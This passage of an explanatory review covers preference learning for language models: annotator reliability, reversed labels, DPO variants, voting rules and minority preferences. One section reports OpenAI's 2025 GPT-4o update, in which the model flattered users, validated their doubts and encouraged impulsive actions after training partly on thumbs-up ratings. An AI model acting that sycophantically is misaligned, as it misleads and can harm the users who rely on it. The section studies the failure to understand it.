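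They tested it on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 comparisons, after reversing some labels at random. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50 means equally good:

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | DPO corrected for the known rate | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | 52.8 |
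| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 55.1 |

The weighted method did better than ordinary DPO even when the researchers reversed no labels, so its advantage doesn't come only from correcting reversed labels. When they did reverse labels, the method found fewer than a third of them, and at most half of the labels it flagged had been reversed.

Luo and colleagues prove that trainers can't detect reversed labels much better with only one label per pair. Even if they knew the true scores, and a label was equally likely to be reversed or not, they would misjudge whether it was reversed with a probability of at least 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where d is the difference between the two answers' scores. For a difference of 1.5, this is 18%, which is also how often a careful annotator picks the worse answer. Distinguishing such a mistake from a reversed label requires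 more labels on the pair or information about the annotator.

Simulations in the same paper show another limit of the weights, which mostly corrected the size of the score differences and did little for the ranking. The researchers measured the angle between the learned preferences and the true ones, which determines how well the model ranks answers. When the wrong labels depended on a feature of the answers, the angle was 34 degrees for the ordinary fit and 32 for the weighted one, compared with 9 degrees with correct labels. When labels were reversed at random, the angle was about 22 degrees for both fits.

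The method has the same sign ambiguity as signed trust. Luo and colleagues note that starting from ordinary DPO leads to the solution that treats the labels as mostly correct. If most labels were wrong, we would expect the method to strengthen the error.

### How consistent real annotators are

The simulated annotators in the control tasks were clearly reliable, noisy or adversarial, but real annotators are harder to classify. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They used the datasets PRISM, in which people rate chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

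By this standard, 20% of the repeated ratings in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their repeated ratings in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and that of an equivalent request in different words at 0.

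Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is normal in annotation and not the fault of a few bad annotators. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so trainers can't easily use them to screen annotators when hiring. The large gap between the two PRISM figures suggests that people with many repeated ratings were more consistent, which is another reason to distinguish the number of annotators from the number of labels.

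A consistency test can identify noisy annotators, but it can't separate reliable annotators from adversarial ones, whose labels are anti-correlated with the correct answers. If an annotator labels the same pair twice and makes independent errors, the two labels agree 68% of the time whether the annotator's reliability is 0.6 or −0.6, and 50% of the time if it is zero. Somebody who has misunderstood the question may even give the same wrong answer every time and pass the test.

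PluriHarms gives a rough idea of how often annotators rank clear cases in the wrong order. Ghafouri and colleagues selected four pairs of prompts in which one was plainly more harmful. Annotators rated the less harmful prompt at least 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 cases. This is a share of ratings, not of annotators. If the errors were spread evenly across annotators and all the other ratings put the prompts in the right order, every annotator would have a reliability of about 0.84 on these pairs.

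The estimates for MultiPref are also mostly favourable. Huang and colleagues put the average annotator's accuracy at 0.65, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Random guessing among three labels would give 0.33. A few annotators scored below 0.4, which they attribute mainly to how few labels those people gave. Someone who is right 65% of the time would get at most one of five labels right about 5% of the time, so if 227 such people each gave five labels, about 12 would look worse than random by chance.

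Neither study measures what share of annotators is anti-correlated. Measuring it would require enough trusted labels to test each annotator separately, because estimates based on agreement between annotators depend on the crowd being right on balance. The available evidence suggests that the crowd is right on balance in ordinary datasets. Cao and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be wrong or inconsistent. Even if all of these were wrong, the average reliability would still be positive, between 0.2 and 0.6.

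Inconsistent ratings can still shift the overall result in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That change doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from how consistency was measured, because people who rate nearly everything as extremely harmful have little room for 15-point differences and so look consistent.

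### Errors that most raters share

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several changes that may together have caused the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings may have favoured agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

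The company still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If the ratings are treated as comparisons, their average reliability may well be positive overall but negative when the choice is between an honest answer and a flattering one. Collecting ratings from more users would then improve the model in most respects but also make it more sycophantic. Estimating each user's reliability wouldn't help either, because the users who preferred flattery would agree with the majority.

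OpenAI's checks had a similar weakness. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The few experts who objected were right to be concerned, although most of their concerns were about tone and style and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy.

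The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This suggests another reason why more ratings might not have helped. Users rated single answers, while some of the harm would appear only over many conversations.

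Trainers can replace human raters with language models, but the models may share errors too. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues combined the judgments of several language models, partly to reduce the bias of any single one. Filtering data this way raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Shared errors would explain the small gain, but so would each model being a weak judge, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues mention.

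Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions with known answers, including school mathematics and science. Their figures imply that a plain majority vote was right about 63% of the time, well below the best single model's 75%. Accuracy rose to 76.9% when they estimated each model's reliability from agreement among the models alone and used how often each model gave each answer over repeated attempts, not just its top choice. This was about as high as with weights based on the correct answers.

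Rozza and colleagues prove that when questions have three or more possible answers, agreement can reveal each model's reliability even if every model does worse than random guessing, provided that errors are independent and fall evenly on the wrong answers. For example, if the models pick the right one of three options only 10% of the time, they pick each wrong option 45% of the time, so the right answer can be identified as the rare one. A comparison has only two options, so one can be rarer whether it is right or wrong, and the frequencies don't show which.

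Asking annotators to choose the best of three answers might therefore expose a crowd that is usually wrong. It wouldn't expose annotators who reverse the ranking, because they would all choose the worst answer and look like a reliable crowd.

Agreement is also misleading if related models tend to give the same wrong answer. Rozza and colleagues tried a version of their method that allows for such shared errors, either within families of models or across the whole pool, but their default version assumes that models err independently. Neither their results nor those of Liu and colleagues show how strongly the errors of AI judges are correlated. If the correlation among nine judges' errors were 0.3, the nine would be equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

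## When opposed judgments are preferences and not errors

An annotator's reliability is defined only if each pair has a right answer, and for many of the questions people ask a language model, there isn't one. Suppose ten annotators compare short, accurate answers with detailed, accurate ones. Six prefer short answers and four prefer detailed ones, and each picks their preferred kind 80% of the time. Short answers then get 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of the labels, and a single model fitted to all the labels scores them 0.24 higher.

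Short answers start slightly ahead, so signed trust keeps the labels of the six annotators who prefer them and reverses the other four's. Short answers then have 80% of the support, and the score gap grows almost sixfold, to 1.39. The four annotators' requests for detail now count as evidence for short answers, and this evidence gets stronger as those requests become more consistent.

The size of the gap matters because training usually penalises a language model for moving away from its starting point. If the model starts out writing both kinds of answer equally often and the penalty has a strength of 1, it will write short answers 56% of the time after pooling and 80% after signed trust. A weaker penalty pushes both figures towards 100%. The trainers could not tell from the learned trust values whether four people had a different preference or had misread the instructions, because both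 cases would produce the same six positive and four negative values.

In the current version of their paper, Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing the judgments of an annotator who persistently disagrees is appropriate only when everyone shares an objective, and that otherwise it could override valid minority views. In the January version, they gave the choice between short and detailed answers as an example of where preferences naturally differ, but argued that such differences are rarely a concern in robotics and control, where the objective is more standard.

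That defence is fair for their own experiments, because Walker-Walk has a built-in reward, so an annotator who prefers a fallen robot is wrong by definition. It is less convincing for robots that work around people, who may reasonably disagree about whether a machine should be fast or quiet.

### What a single reward learns from mixed preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. The Borda count, a well-known voting rule, scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

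With only two kinds of answer, the one preferred in more than half of the labels has the higher Borda count, but with three, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose a dataset contains short, detailed and very long answers, and ten annotators follow their own rankings without mistakes. If six rank short first, then detailed, then very long, and four rank detailed first, then very long, then short, detailed answers have the highest Borda count.

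| | Wins against short | Wins against detailed | Wins against very long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Very long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer short answers to both alternatives, but the reward model scores detailed answers highest, because they beat very long ones every time.

The outcome therefore depends on which answers the trainers happened to include. In the example, if short and detailed answers are equally common, short ranks first when fewer than a fifth of all answers are very long, and detailed ranks first when more are. Collecting more comparisons from the same mixture only makes the result more certain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same weakness, even with unlimited data.

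Shirali and colleagues tested how often this matters using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each option and calculated the Borda counts for different mixtures of options. Changing the mixture could change the ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136 of those.

Annotators can also gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the six annotators in the table falsely report that they prefer very long answers to detailed ones, the average for detailed answers drops from 70% to 40%, and short answers win.

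### How much people care

Comparisons record which answer somebody prefers, but not directly how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on the users' comparisons leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the few who need the money. Signed trust would worsen this by counting the low-income students' labels as further votes against the information.

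One alternative is to maximise the average reward across users, so that strong preferences count for more. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn even the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. In the original example of short and detailed answers, the average score gap is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.28 in favour of short answers. Now suppose the six pick short answers 93% of the time and the four pick detailed ones 99.5% of the time. Short answers still get 56% of the labels, but the gaps are now 2.59 for the six and 5.29 for the four, so the average favours detailed answers by 0.57. If nobody recorded who gave each label, the two datasets look identical.

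The calculation treats one person's score gap as comparable with another's, which is debatable. An annotator may be consistent because the difference is easy to see, even if it isn't important to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving weight to intensity risks making a system cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

### When the majority's choice does win

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference-based training of language models. It gives two conditions, either of which ensures that an answer that beats every other answer in pairwise majority votes gets the reward model's highest score. Under either condition, if the majority votes form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

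The first condition is that exactly one person labels each possible pair of answers to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues consider this common, because a second label doubles the cost, and suggest it is one reason RLHF works as well as it does. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs in the table, short answers win both of their comparisons 36% of the time and detailed answers win both of theirs 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers get equal scores. The reward model fits these labels, which often differ from what most annotators want.

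A real reward model also generalises across prompts, so different people's labels on similar pairs influence the same scores. This should bring the result back towards a Borda count.

The second condition is that the trainers collect several labels per pair and replace them with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Xiao and colleagues show that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. Short answers beat both other kinds, detailed answers beat only very long ones, and very long answers beat neither, so the majority's favourite ranks first.

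Combining labels by majority vote protects the majority at the minority's expense, since the combined label doesn't show how close the vote was. Xiao and colleagues themselves question whether the majority should always win. If three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, a model that always gives the first answer ignores two people. They suggest giving the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. An ordinary fit to all five labels produces these proportions if the model chooses answers with probabilities based on their scores.

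### Asking the same person twice

Before choosing between these rules, trainers need to know whether their annotators form two groups with lasting preferences or are simply undecided. Anonymous labels don't show which, because ten undecided annotators who each picked short answers 56% of the time would produce the same dataset as a group split six to four. A few labels from different people may not distinguish the two cases either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people judge hateful and offensive posts, points out that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could be a real difference or one person's misreading.

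Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that repeat labels can separate the two cases. The trainers measure how often two different annotators disagree on a pair, then subtract how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier label. The result is half of what the paper calls persistent disagreement. The paper defines this by subtracting each annotator's chance of choosing the detailed answer from their chance of choosing the short one, then taking the variance across annotators.

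For large crowds with the proportions in the example, the figures are:

| | Six against four | Everyone undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for short answers | 56% | 56% |
| Two annotators disagree | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| One annotator disagrees with their earlier label | 32% | 49.3% |
| Difference | 17.3 points | 0 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.346 | 0 |

The repeats have to be independent. If undecided annotators remember half of their first answers and repeat them, they disagree with themselves only 25% of the time, and the trainers would find a large, lasting disagreement that doesn't exist. A separate problem is that forced choices make people with no preference pick something, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend also collecting some labels with an option to abstain. They tested their method only on synthetic data.

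*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, had participants repeat only 75 comparisons in a second session. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The overall rate happens to match the six-against-four example, but we can't tell how much disagreement lasts without also knowing how often different people disagree on the same pairs.

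Even perfect repeat data wouldn't show who is right. Suppose the four annotators in the example misread the instructions and everyone should have chosen short answers. The four would still pick detailed answers 80% of the time, so every number in the table would stay the same. The numbers would also stay the same if the other six had misread the instructions instead. Even when there is no lasting disagreement, all the annotators may share the same mistake.

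Ghafouri and colleagues describe how honest annotators can interpret "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each gives consistent labels that reflect a real preference, though perhaps about a quality the trainers didn't intend to measure. If the annotators have different values, it may make sense to personalise the system, but if they have read the question differently, the trainers should fix the question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they interpret the criteria and checking whether particular questions work differently across groups. Trainers could also clarify the instructions and collect the labels again, which should reduce any disagreement caused by misreading.

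### Finding a minority in the crowd

If the disagreement lasts, the next step is to find out which annotators belong to which group. Chhan and colleagues do this with the spectral meta-learner, a 2014 method that calculates a weight for each annotator from the pattern of agreement across the crowd. They simulated 15 annotators who all labelled the same 100 pairs of clips of a one-legged robot. Eleven preferred it to move forward quickly, and four preferred it to jump high.

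When the clips came from a policy trained for 25,000 steps, the weights split into two groups at about zero. In a larger crowd of 110 annotators against 40, a standard clustering method correctly found two groups from the weights and assigned annotators to them fairly reliably. Combining the labels within each group then gave wrong labels on about 1% of pairs for the minority and none for the majority.

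After 100,000 training steps, the robot had learned both to move forward and to jump. Clips with more forward speed also had higher jumps, so both groups chose the same clips and could no longer be told apart. Trainers who want to find a minority therefore need pairs on which the possible goals conflict. If they can't find any, the difference in goals doesn't yet affect the robot's behaviour.

The same weights can be used to detect a minority or to override it. In the method's usual weighted vote, a negative weight reverses an annotator's labels, just as signed trust does. Chhan and colleagues avoid this by using the weights to divide the crowd into groups and then treating each group separately. The 2014 work used the same pattern to detect "cartels" that try to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues take it as a sign of a different goal, and we can't tell from the labels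 alone which interpretation is right.

Chhan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people and left crowds in which each person labels only some of the pairs for future work.

### Learning for several types of user

Once trainers know the groups, they can fit a reward model to each. In the six-against-four example, 1,000 comparisons would give the majority's model 600 labels and the minority's 400. Signed trust would use all 1,000 to train the majority's model, so separate models leave the majority with 40% less data. But the minority gets a model of its own preferences, and collecting more comparisons improves both models. With twenty equal groups, the same 1,000 comparisons would give each model only 50 labels.

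Using separate models also means training and storing each one, and the system needs to know which type of user it is serving. When it can't, a single policy has to suit everyone. Shirali and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward across types, and they study how much information about annotators this requires.

For a modest improvement, trainers need only pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person. These pairs show how much preferences vary between people, which trainers can use to correct DPO's formula. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured responses on either side of it, which had a higher average reward.

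To get an exact answer, Shirali and colleagues have every annotator type label every pair, then train only on the pairs where all types agree. These unanimous labels contain information about how strong each type's preferences are. Suppose two groups of equal size pick short answers 93% of the time and detailed answers 99.5% of the time. They agree on only 7.4% of pairs, and 94% of those agreements favor the detailed answer, because the first group picks against its usual preference more often. The method correctly learns that detailed answers have the higher average reward, but it discards over 92% of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the best one must discard every disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this loss of data, because the models' scores can be averaged and used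 to relabel all the pairs.

They tested the unanimous-label method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three types of simulated annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get unanimous labels, they kept sampling judgments on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

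Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require annotators' identities. It gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that people judged the answer by conflicting standards. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment gave the harmful answer the higher score on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced that rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The ranges depend on modelling assumptions, though, because researchers can't tell lasting disagreement from inconsistency using anonymous labels alone.

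### One shared target or several

Assuming a single target is reasonable when annotators understand the question the same way, their views are stable, and the interface records those views accurately. Ghafouri and colleagues think many comparisons with clear differences in quality meet these conditions. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts much of the criticism of single-target training but argues that some shared, non-negotiable objectives must come first, even though this rules out many preferences people have.

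The case for several targets is strongest when more than one answer is acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what an aggregate measures in such cases, and notes that even methods designed for diverse preferences can select one answer and lose the acceptable alternatives. In the example of short and detailed answers, the 56% share of labels reflects the makeup of the crowd and doesn't show which answer is better for the person asking.

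Most datasets probably contain both kinds of question. Suppose half the pairs that the ten annotators compare differ in factual accuracy, and all ten pick the accurate answer 80% of the time. The other half differ in length, and the annotators split six against four as before. The four who like detail agree with the majority on accuracy as often as they oppose it on length. The single trust value that best fits both halves is therefore zero, so signed trust would give these four people's judgments no weight, including their good judgments about facts.

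Trainers can avoid this by asking about accuracy and length separately. They could then estimate how reliable each annotator is on accuracy and reverse accuracy labels if necessary, while keeping the judgments about length as preferences. They would have to decide in advance which disagreements can be mistakes. Shirali and colleagues regard the related choice of how to combine people's rewards as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged groups more weight.
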